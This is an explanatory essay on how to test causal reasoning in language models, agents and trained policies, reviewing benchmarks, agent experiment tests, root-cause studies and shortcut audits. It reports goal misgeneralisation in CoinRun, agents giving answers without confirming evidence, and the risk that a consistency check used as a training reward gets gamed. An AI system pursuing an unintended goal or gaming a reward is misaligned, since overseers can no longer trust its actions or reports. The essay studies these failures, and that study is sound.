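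Fine-tuning, or extra training on questions of the same kind, raised the best model's score to 94.7. Its score fell to 67.9 when Jin and colleagues renamed the variables in the test, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, and to 55.5 when they reworded the conclusions instead. Another model, GPT2-Large, dropped from 94.3 to 32.0 after the renaming. Neither change affects the logic, so the models had evidently learned to rely on spurious cues in the wording.

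Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, tested newer models on Corr2Cause. They asked a model simple questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set the value of another, and a separate program used the replies to update the probability of each candidate graph. This method matched the fine-tuned models without any extra training, though its performance is partly due to the program.

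Roy and Parbhoo also prove that, under certain technical assumptions, fine-tuning and prompting must fail at this task, but their motivating example doesn't fit the test. They say that two graphs with identical correlations need opposite answers, but Corr2Cause's rule gives both the same answer. Their extended test, which has up to 24 variables, contains only "not valid" cases, so a model could score 100% by always answering "not valid".

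### Analysing data

CausalPitfalls, the main test in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gives a model a table of more than 500 rows and a question that contains a statistical trap. The 75 questions come in 15 groups of five, and each question in a group has fewer hints than the one before. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version includes the name of the confounder and an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest is just the question of whether the treatment affects the outcome.

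Of the ten models that Du and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o4-mini did best, scoring 40.7% when it read the data directly and 43.0% when it could write code to analyse them. Its score fell from 60.7% on the easiest questions to 17.8% on the hardest when it read the data directly, and from 56.7% to 32.8% when it used code. The score on the hardest questions matters most, because nobody on a real ward will tell the agent which confounder to worry about.

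Models lose some marks for reasons that have little to do with causal reasoning. A model that has to read 500 rows without code may get the arithmetic wrong. The rubric for Simpson's paradox gives full marks only if the answer says that the overall figures are misleading, so a model that adjusts without saying this can lose marks even when its result is right. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its marks differed from human graders' by an average of 11% of the available marks. Du and colleagues presented the work at a 2026 conference, but all ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

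*CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a more realistic task. It has more than 300 questions from published studies, textbook examples and simulations. A model gets a dataset, a description of it and a plain question, such as what effect education has on earnings. The model must then choose a method and variables, run the analysis and interpret the result. The reference answer to the education question comes from a 1993 study by the economist David Card. People who stay in school longer may differ in ways that nobody recorded, so Card used the presence of a nearby college as an instrument, a variable that affects earnings only through education.

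GPT-5-mini's F1 score for choosing the right method averaged about 82 on the textbook and simulated questions, but only 54 on the real studies. Of four OpenAI models, o3 did best on the real studies, with 64.6. It identified the right outcome variable 95% of the time, but the right variables to control for only 52% of the time. *CauSciBench* reports that the models often fell back on methods that measure correlation, which in the invented hospital would mean reading the bottom row.

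The agent *Causal AI Scientist* addresses this weakness by guiding the model through a decision tree of methods and checking each method's assumptions against the data. It had the best average score across model families on CauSciBench, though some leading models did better with other prompts.

CauSciBench counts an estimate as correct only if it is within 5% of the published one, a margin that can be much narrower than the uncertainty in the published estimate. Card's estimate, for example, was 0.132 with a standard error of 0.049, and the model has to come within about 0.007, a seventh of that standard error. The test therefore measures how well a model reproduces a published analysis, and a careful analyst who made different but defensible choices could fail it. *InterveneBench* (2026) also criticizes CauSciBench for supplying the data in advance, so that the model never has to design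 a study.

### Grading an open answer

Many what-if questions have no single right answer. WhatIfBench, the test that Wang and colleagues introduced in *The Illusion of What If*, has 220 of them, collected from sites such as Quora and xkcd's What If. One asks what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The same six models also took CounterBench and IfQA, a test of short-answer questions with a counterfactual premise:

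| Model | WhatIfBench | IfQA | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 92.6 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 91.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 90.0 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.1 | 90.4 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 93.0 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 89.7 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.5's score of 64.62% is the average of two parts, not the share of questions it got right. For the first part, another language model, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into claims and causal links and judges whether each link is explicitly stated in the answer. The share of links it accepts is the process score. For the second part, GPT-5.4 grades the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms.

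The process score doesn't check whether the links are true, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model answers that without smartphones the tides would be weaker, because phone signals pull on the sea. That link is clearly stated, so it should get full credit, though a false claim can still lower the other half of the score if the judge notices it. A true link left implicit gets no credit, even though the models were told only to answer "carefully and directly", not to spell out every step.

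When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, the six models ranked in the same order and their final scores changed by only 0.63 points on average. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 wasn't favouring its own family. Because both judges followed the same instructions, their agreement isn't evidence that the stated links are true.

The table also shows that a model's rank on one counterfactual test is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Qwen3-Max came first on IfQA and last on CounterBench. The models' order on WhatIfBench closely matches their order on a general index of AI ability, with a rank correlation of 0.94. WhatIfBench may therefore largely measure how well a model writes a thorough explanation, though six models are too few to be sure.

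### A check that needs no answer key

*Better Think Thrice* proposes a check called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes the question and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match.

For example, a tester can ask the model how many of the invented hospital's 200 patients would survive if all of them got the drug. The right answer is 155. The tester then asks what would happen if nobody got it, for which the right answer is 140, and then reverses the change. The answer should be 155 again. If the model said 155 the first time and now says 150, the tester can detect the error without knowing the right answer, because the two answers should match.

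But a model that relies on the bottom row of the hospital's records will answer 134, then 164, then 134. It passes, although all three answers are wrong and would lead the hospital to stop using the drug. *Better Think Thrice* counts it as an advantage that a model can pass with a wrong answer, because this separates consistency from accuracy. That makes sense for a slip in arithmetic, but the error here is confounding, which a test of causal reasoning ought to catch.

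*Better Think Thrice* also argues that the third answer depends on the second being correct. But the third can be correct even when the second is wrong, because undoing the change brings back the original question, and the model can solve it afresh or copy its first answer. Copying is a particular risk if developers use the check as a training reward. Running the three steps separately, so that the model can't see its first answer, reduces this risk.

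The check did help as a filter. Small open models usually did better on altered school maths problems when they kept trying until their first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. Results on altered programming problems were mixed. In the failures the paper examines closely, the model had usually not undone the change properly. A tester can therefore treat a failed check as a warning but can infer very little from a pass.

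### Choosing the questions

Anyone testing a model for a particular job should write some of the questions privately. Questions based on recent material are realistic, but they stop being a fair test once a newer model has trained on them. Invented questions remain useful as long as they stay secret, but they leave out background knowledge that the model would rightly use at work, such as the fact that sicker patients tend to get more treatment. Using both kinds helps because a model that does well only on the familiar cases is probably relying on memory.

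Renaming takes little effort, so testers can do it for every question. They should ask each question several times, with neutral names, names that suggest the right answer and names that suggest the wrong one, and give credit only if the model gets every version right. They should also include many cases with no causal link, because a one-sided test would reward a model for favoring one kind of answer. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) report in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that GPT models have tended to infer causes where there are none, while Qwen models have tended to answer that the information is insufficient even when it is sufficient.

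Testers must also decide whether to score answers or reasoning. Answers are easy to mark when a known causal model generated the data, but Zhao and colleagues point out that final answers don't show why a language model failed and that multiple-choice questions encourage shortcuts. Scoring the reasoning can reveal that the model overlooked a confounder, but the judge must check the facts as well as the wording. For a high-stakes use, I'd be inclined to score every answer and have an expert read the reasoning for a sample.

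A good score on a test like this is evidence that the model can answer similar causal questions when someone else poses them. Such a model could help a hospital analyst who asks whether the drug works and supplies records that include severity. An agent running the ward would also have to notice that the question needed asking and find out what the records leave out, which a written test doesn't measure.

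## Testing whether an agent can find a cause by experiment

If the ward's records leave out something important, an agent can often find it only by changing something and watching what happens. To test this skill, you need a system that the agent can experiment on and whose causes you already know, so you can grade its answer. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) built hundreds of such systems and traced every experiment that language models ran on them.

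### Fifteen experiments on a broken system

In the main part of the test, ACED-REPAIR, the output of a greenhouse, data centre, hospital ward or other production system has dropped. The agent must find out why and recommend a fix. It gets a report listing about 25 controls it can set and 26 signals it can measure. Some controls act on the cause, while others relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing. A hidden causal model determines the result of anything the agent tries.

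In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12 pulses a day, although the best setting is about 26. This makes micronutrients unavailable to the plants, which damages the leaves and lowers the yield. The agent can measure the dead leaf tissue but not the availability of micronutrients. Three treatments reduce the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture rise and fall with the yield, but only because all three depend on when the crop was planted, which the agent can't observe.

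On each turn, the agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, analyse its data with code, or submit an answer. It gets 15 experiments. It sees only the latest result and its own notes, so it has to write down anything it will need later or recover it with code.

The simulator then applies the recommended fix and calculates

score = (outcome with the fix − outcome with no change) / (outcome with the best fix − outcome with no change)

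A fix that makes things worse scores zero, and a fix needs 0.9 to pass. In the greenhouse, the right irrigation raises the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre, so a passing fix has to achieve 90% of that gain, for a yield of about 1,005. The score is based on the system's true goal, which can differ from the outcome reported to the agent. The agent must also explain the fault by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, listing the signals that merely correlate with the outcome, and saying which way each important control works. Chen and colleagues accept a case only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

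GPT-6 Astra had an acceptance rate of 43%, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The models found fixes more often than they could explain them, and GPT-6 Astra fixed 53% of the cases. How often a model succeeded depended heavily on which of nine causal structures the case contained:

| What makes the case misleading | Claude Opus 5.5 fixed | GPT-6 Astra fixed | GPT-6.1 Sol fixed |
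|---|---|---|---|
| A signal moves with the outcome but doesn't affect it | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The records contain only selected cases | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| The records suggest moving the right control the wrong way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| The right control works only at a middling dose | 37% | 72% | 61% |
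| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two independent causes each need a fix | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 attempted all 540 cases once. The GPT-6 models attempted a sample of 54 cases three times, so each of their figures comes from 18 attempts, and a figure of 6% represents one success.

The last two rows may partly show the same weakness. When a case had two independent causes, agents rarely recommended fixes for both. The subgroup cases also contain a second cause that needs its own fix, and in three of them Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly which units to treat but left out the fix for the other cause. An agent with this habit might correctly trace a ward's infections to a contaminated sink but never discover that the new disinfectant doesn't work.

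### Where investigations stop

Because the simulator can grade any combination of settings, Chen and colleagues could check whether an agent had tried a working fix before it answered. Agents could recognise a working fix once they had tried it, and recommended it 95% of the time, but most agents never tried one.

The models failed at different steps. Most open-weight models tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself, in fewer than half of the cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 59% of its cases, but tested every such control in the helpful direction in only 44%. The GPT-6 models did this in almost 90% of their cases, yet only about half of their investigations included a working fix. Their failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose. Chen and colleagues note that this record shows which step an agent missed, but not whether it did so because of poor causal reasoning,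 poor statistics or a poor search.

Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. This may not matter if the system never changes again, but an agent that knows only that more irrigation worked has little basis for judging whether it will work with a different crop.

Some agents might fail simply because they forget earlier results. When Chen and colleagues showed the models their full history on every turn, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 52% of the cases, up from 39%, but its explanations hardly improved. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear change.

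These gains are uncertain because scores can differ substantially between identical runs. Two runs of GPT-6.1 Sol with nothing changed differed by 20 points, with a p-value of 0.003. GPT-6 Astra's improvement has a p-value of 0.02 on the same test, which usually counts as statistically significant, but it could also reflect variation between runs. Full memory probably does help some models, but a single run with it is weak evidence of how much.

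### A short script does almost as well

Chen and colleagues also tried a procedure that uses no language model. It measures the system once, ranks the settings by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then adjusts the dose of the best one or two. It fixed 51% of the 54 cases, about one case fewer than GPT-6 Astra. On the full set of 540, it fixed 53%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Choosing controls and doses at random fixed 13% of the 54 cases.

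The procedure does well because it uses correlation only to decide what to test first, and then checks by experiment. It has some unfair advantages, since it keeps all its data in memory and its designers knew what kind of problem to expect. It also explains the mechanism poorly, and it fixed none of the cases with two causes or a subgroup. Still, a short script can match an agent on the easier cases, which matters to anyone paying for an agent to do this work.

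ACED's results may not carry over directly to real systems. Chen and colleagues gave the variables realistic names but assigned their causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help. This prevents agents from answering from memory, a persistent problem with written causal tests, but it may underrate agents in settings where expertise would narrow the search. The simulations also leave out measurement error and changes over time. The paper doesn't cover the stronger models released in November 2026, so its scores may already understate what the best agents can do.

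For a hospital, ACED's most important omission is the harm that experiments can do. Fifteen experiments on 400 patients each would involve 6,000 people, some of whom would get harmful settings. ACED grades only the final recommendation, so harm done along the way doesn't lower an agent's score.

### When someone else asks the question

ACED's second part, ACED-QUERY, also lets agents experiment on a hidden causal model, but gives them a specific question, such as whether one named variable affects another. On the simplest yes-or-no questions, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% with at least one of the agent designs tested. On a harder set, which included choosing between interventions, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94% with its best design.

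Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the harder set but recommended a working fix in only one of the 54 repair cases. An agent can therefore be very good at answering a causal question by experiment even if it can rarely work out which question to ask. A hospital can learn little from a high score on specified questions about how the agent will behave when survival drops and nobody knows why.

The hardest decisions in ACED-QUERY required improving one outcome without harming another. In one case, the agent had to speed up the detection of a disorder without causing more false alarms. Across models, about half of the answers to such questions were right. The harder set also has flaws. The right answer to seven of its ten list questions is an empty list, which rewards caution, and the grader would mark any answer to one of the decisions as wrong.

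### Causes that work only together

ACED's cases with two controls that work in combination resemble the "blicket detector", a much older test that psychologists use to study how children learn about causes. The detector is a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. The child must work out which objects matter and whether any one of them is enough or all of them must be present.

Suppose there are four objects, A to D, and only A and B matter. If either one is enough to light up the machine, testing each object alone shows which ones matter, because the machine lights up for A and B but not for C or D. If the machine needs both, it stays dark in all four tests. Assuming the machine works, the learner then knows that at least two objects must be present, but any of 11 combinations could still be the right one. Experimenters are often told to change one thing at a time, but a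 learner who only tests objects singly will never find the combination that lights up this machine.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave a version of this task to six language models and to adults recruited online. An answer counted only if it had both the objects and the rule right:

| | Any one object is enough | All the objects are needed |
|---|---|---|
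| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

Every model did worse when the machine needed all the objects, and so did people. Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers. But they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 scored 92% on the harder rule, well above the average adult's 67%.

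These models date from 2025, and the basic task no longer distinguishes between good models. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always solved it under either rule. They made the task harder by changing the rule without notice after the agent had lit up the machine a few times. A deployed agent faces the same problem when a treatment that has worked for months stops working.

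When the new rule was easy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 87% of 110 attempts without special help. In attempts where it made the machine light up at least once more after the change, it was right 97.5% of the time. Most of its errors happened when its last successful test triggered the change and it submitted the old rule without testing again. No agent could have known about the change at that point, but one more test would usually have revealed it.

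Most of the researchers work for Amigo AI, which was testing its own software for guiding agents. With the full version of the software, the model was right in 98 of the 110 attempts, only two more than without it. The software helped more when the new rule required three objects together. However, it includes a monitor specifically for rule changes, so the designers had already supplied the idea that the agent needed. The software gave no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered or the machine worked only 70% of the time, although it had monitors for these possibilities too.

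### Looking for evidence against a guess

An agent can run many experiments and still learn little if it chooses ones that would give the results it expects even if its hypothesis were wrong. Suppose an agent suspects that a new software release caused an outage, and it checks only servers running that release. All of them are failing, so the agent grows more confident. If it had checked even one server without the release, it might have found that server failing too.

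*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this habit with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and must find the hidden rule they follow by proposing other triples and being told whether each one fits. A player who guesses "rising even numbers" might propose 8, 10 and 12, but that triple would also fit if the rule were just "rising numbers". Proposing 1, 2 and 3 would separate the two rules, because it fits only the second.

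Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven model configurations, counting a model with and without its reasoning mode as two. All of them proposed more triples that fitted their current guess at the rule than triples that did not. Configurations that more often proposed triples that did not fit their guess generally found more of the rules. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%.

They then told the models either to propose a triple with the opposite of some property of the last one, or to look for two complementary rules at once. They report that such instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for the six configurations that reason before answering. The other five averaged 19% without either instruction, 25% with the first, and 13% with the second.

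Confirmation bias doesn't fully explain the results. Turning on the Qwen models' reasoning mode raised their success rates a lot, even though an even smaller share of the triples they proposed could disprove their guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues also acknowledge that a test that fits the guess can be the informative one if the true rule is narrower than the guess. But an instruction to look for counterexamples takes almost no effort to add, and a similar instruction raised Qwen3-32B's success on a blicket task from 57% to 86% in reasoning mode.

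### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

Passive training can also teach a system how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network this way, and it found and used a causal link that never occurred in its training. They explain that a system can copy a general procedure for experimenting, such as changing each variable in turn, from an expert. Carrying out the procedure on a new problem gives the system the evidence it needs, and it can also learn from examples how to use evidence to reach a goal.

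In another of their tests, a network received ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered. It learned from recordings of an expert who experimented only on the relevant variables. When the cue indicated a combination that had never appeared in the recordings, the network still tested each relevant variable once and none of the others.

They also tried Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game about the colour, shape and texture of objects. One of these properties determined the reward, and the model had to find out which by experiment. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered two of the properties. The model could also handle the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

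This is good evidence that passive training doesn't rule out experimentation, but it doesn't show that today's agents experiment well in unfamiliar systems. Lampinen and colleagues told their network which variables mattered, whereas an agent in ACED has to find the few that matter among about 25, and many of the weaker models fail at this step.

### Tracing cloud failures

When an online service breaks, engineers have to trace the symptom back through many connected programs to the original fault. Of the real jobs that researchers have tested recently, this is probably the closest to ACED's task. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) caused 754 faults in two demonstration systems, an online shop and a train-ticket service, and recorded what the diagnostic tools returned. Agents could then investigate the same failures by choosing which logs, settings and source files to look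 at.

The best of eleven models named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78% of the shop cases and 68% of the ticket cases. On the ticket service, GPT-5 solved 88% of the faults labelled easy, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard faults were overloaded processors and slow or unreliable connections, which can occur while every component looks healthy.

GPT-5 also gave the right answer without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33% of the shop cases and 29% of the ticket cases. Wang and colleagues examined 100 such investigations by three models and found that in 73, the agent stopped at a telling error message without checking what caused it. In another 22, the agent guessed between explanations that the evidence couldn't distinguish. In the remaining five, it established the cause in a valid way that the graders hadn't listed. Accuracy alone doesn't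 show whether an agent confirmed the cause, which an engineer needs to know before changing a live system on its advice.

Real data from companies are harder. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods solved at most 15.2% of the failures in OpenRCA, a collection from three enterprise systems. Its own method raised this to between 40.6% and 43.9% by having ordinary software pick out the anomalies first, so the language model only had to interpret them. Most of the remaining difficulty lay in judging evidence that the software had already found. In ACED, where agents have to produce their own evidence, the main difficulty was finding a fix that works. The weakness you see in an agent may therefore depend on how much of the search someone has already done for it.

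Letting a model investigate step by step doesn't guarantee better answers either. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six older open models in 48,000 simulated runs. On one of its two datasets, the best model had the right fault among its top three guesses 36% of the time when it received all the information at once. When it investigated with tools, the figure was 35% or 30%, depending on the method. The models' errors included blaming the component that reported a symptom instead of the symptom's source, and settling on one explanation too early.

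The agents in these studies could look at a system but not change it. A human engineer might undo the latest release and see whether the errors stop, which is often the quickest way to settle an argument about the cause.

### Ordering tests is different from intervening

The medical results look much better. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests to solve simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. This is strong evidence that an AI system can choose what to find out next and draw the right conclusion from what it learns.

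But a blood test reveals something already true of the patient and normally doesn't change the disease, so even a well-chosen series of tests is observation rather than intervention. The tests give the hospital P(disease | results), but to choose a treatment it also needs P(recovery | do(treatment)). For a known disease, this usually comes from trials that somebody else ran, whereas in ACED the agent has to run the trials itself.

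Medical knowledge also helps with diagnosis, whereas such knowledge is useless in ACED because the causal roles are random. The two results are therefore consistent. A system may be much better than most doctors at recognising a known disease but poor at working out why a new strain on the ward doesn't respond to the usual drug.

### Testing your own agent

Testing should start in a simulation or test copy of your own system, where you can create faults and know their causes. Past incidents are a good source of cases. The test set should also include cases with two independent causes, cases where a treatment suits only one subgroup, and cases where the number on the dashboard improves but the real outcome doesn't. A few cases should have no fault, because an agent that always recommends a change will eventually break something that works. Some cases should have realistic causal roles and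 others should have the roles shuffled, to show how much the agent relies on what it already knows.

The test should give the agent the same tools, memory and number of experiments that it will have in use. It should penalize harm done during the investigation and forbid any experiment that wouldn't be allowed on the live system. In some cases, the cause should change partway through, to show whether the agent checks again before it answers.

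Evaluators should grade the agent's fix by applying it to new cases and measuring the outcome that matters, and grade its explanation separately. They should also record every experiment, so that when the agent fails they can see whether it never adjusted the right control, moved it in the wrong direction, moved it by the wrong amount, or stopped after finding the first of two causes. Each failure suggests a different remedy. For example, an agent that stops too early might only need an instruction to look for a second cause.

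Evaluators should run every case at least three times, and preferably more. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rates in three identical runs were 43%, 22% and 31%, so a buyer who saw only the first run would have thought it twice as good as a buyer who saw only the second. Evaluators also need enough cases, because with 54 cases and a success rate of about 43%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of cases alone is about 13 percentage points either way. Measuring how consistent an agent is from run to run is part of the wider problem of estimating its failure rate.

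The final test compares the agent with a simple procedure like Chen and colleagues' ranking script, and with one that picks controls at random, on the same cases and budget. If the agent can't beat the script, it is better to use the script, or to give it to the agent as a tool and test the combination. If the agent wins only on certain kinds of case, it helps to check how often those come up in your own incident records before deciding whether the agent is worth the extra risk.

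## Checking which cues a trained policy relies on

You can inspect the experiments an agent runs when it investigates a fault, but a policy that steers a car or a robot arm usually produces actions without any explanation. To find out which cues the policy relies on, you have to experiment on it by changing one thing in its input and seeing whether its action changes.

Most of these policies are trained by imitation learning, reinforcement learning or both. Imitation learning trains a network to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation, and a correct prediction scores the same whichever features the network used. Reinforcement learning scores a policy on the reward it collects, regardless of the rule that produced its actions. Neither method removes a spurious cue that works throughout training.

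### Why more information can make a policy worse

The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings of an expert, except that the dashboard is hidden from the second. Both predict the expert's actions accurately, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings because the expert decided when to brake. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it can fail to brake for a pedestrian.

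This is causal confusion, in which the policy treats an effect of the expert's action, or something else that accompanies it, as the cause. The usual check measures how well the network predicts expert actions in held-out recordings, but the light is just as informative in those recordings. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a realistic driving game in which one network also saw the car's recent path. It predicted held-out driving better than a network without that history, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions.

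They intervene to find out which inputs matter. With n input variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they train one network with random sets of inputs hidden, which lets it act as any of the 2ⁿ policies. Then they either run some of these policies and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. Policies that ignore the brake light would earn more than policies that rely on it. On two simple control tasks, they identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trial runs.

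Trial runs are fine in a simulator but would be very dangerous on a road, since half of the candidate policies would ignore pedestrians. The method also needs separate, meaningful variables as inputs, which camera images don't provide. On Atari games, a second network first had to extract variables from the images. Trial runs still helped there, but asking the expert did not.

### The copycat problem

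Past actions are an especially common spurious cue. Suppose a recording contains 100 time steps of waiting at a red light and then 100 of driving. A policy that always repeats the previous action would get more than 99% of the steps right, missing only the one where the car sets off, but it would never leave the junction. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). It can arise even when the network isn't given the previous action, because that action can often be inferred from two successive observations.

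They tested for it by training a small separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. On all six simulated robots, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error for the imitator was an eighth of that for the expert. Some imitators of a running robot never started moving. This check takes little compute and requires no knowledge of what causes what, but it can detect only this one cue.

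### Asthma, X-rays and a coin

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues describe a 1990s project that trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If the hospital had used the rule to send these patients home, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

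The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided against using it on patients because nobody could read its rules to check whether it had learned the asthma pattern or others like it. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the same kind of data and found similar patterns for chronic lung disease and heart disease.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images mostly came from different collections, so anything that identified the collection also predicted the diagnosis. The networks did almost perfectly on held-out images from the same collections and much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers highlighted influential regions and generated altered images, and found that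 the networks relied partly on text markers and the edges of the image, which have nothing to do with the lungs.

The third case comes from reinforcement learning. In CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in even a few per cent of the training levels made them do this much less often.

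The copycat car relies on the wrong cue and drives badly, so anyone watching can see that something is wrong. The CoinRun agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. This can be more dangerous, because the agent uses all its skill to pursue an outcome nobody wanted. It is also harder to diagnose, because "reach the end" and "keep moving right" both fit what the CoinRun agent did. Telling them apart would require levels where the two rules lead to different actions. A test for wrong goals should therefore record what the agent does instead of the task, as well as whether it fails.

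### Robots that follow the camera instead of the instruction

Recent robot tests do record this. They use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained such models on two tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. During training, the camera filmed each task from a different angle. In the test, they swapped the angles, so the instruction called for one task and the view suggested the other. They counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl.

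| Model | Success, usual angle | Success, swapped angle | Shortcut, swapped angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

The first three models almost always reached for the bowl associated with the camera angle. SmolVLA also failed, but it didn't perform the task associated with that angle, so the unfamiliar combination seems to have made its movements clumsy rather than directing it to the wrong task. Success rates alone would have made the four models look about equally bad. All four trained on the same demonstrations, so how easily the camera angle misdirects a policy also depends on the model. In π0, the camera angle shifted the early layers' representation of the action towards the wrong task. In SmolVLA, the later layers used the instruction to shift the representation back.

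Kim, Kim and colleagues ran a larger version in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), with ten tasks, five filmed from the left and five from the right. When they swapped the sides, their base model never completed the instructed task and attempted a task from the other group 73% of the time.

Both tests deliberately create a perfect link between view and task, so these rates measure how readily a model adopts a shortcut when its data contain one, not how often robots in use take shortcuts. The problem also occurs outside simulation. Gerigk and colleagues trained a real robot to move a green cup to the right, and a purple cup to the left with a blue towel in the background. When they swapped the cues, one SmolVLA variant followed the cues instead of the instruction in every trial.

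A developer can also look for shortcuts without running the robot. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbot*, give the policy pairs of inputs that differ by one edit. Some edits shouldn't change the action, such as adding an object away from the arm's path. Others should change it by a known amount, such as naming a different target. If R is how much the policy moves when it shouldn't, and S is the share of the required change that it makes when it should,

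score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores its camera never reacts to a stray object, so R is 0, but S is also 0, which makes the score 0. A policy with S = 0.6 and R = 0.2 scores 0.69. Across 36 trained versions of a robot policy, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well the policies avoided shortcut failures on the real robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. A person still has to decide which edits should affect the policy's actions.

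### Auditing a driving planner one object at a time

Driving has the same problem, with less tolerance for trial runs. An end-to-end planner is a network that turns camera images into a planned path for the next few seconds, and most such planners learn by imitation. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, present a way to audit one without retraining it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the planner on a scene and save the planned path.
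2. Delete one detected object from the planner's internal list, plan again and measure how far the path moves. Do this for every object, then divide each result by the largest one in the scene. This gives the object's influence, from 0 to 1.
3. Calculate from the object's position, speed and type whether it could physically matter. This relevance, also from 0 to 1, is the detector's confidence × the larger of two numbers (how much the object overlaps the car's path, and how soon the two would collide) × a weight for the type of object.
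4. Multiply influence by (1 − relevance), and flag the object if the result is above 0.5. Objects with a relevance of 0.6 or more are exempt.

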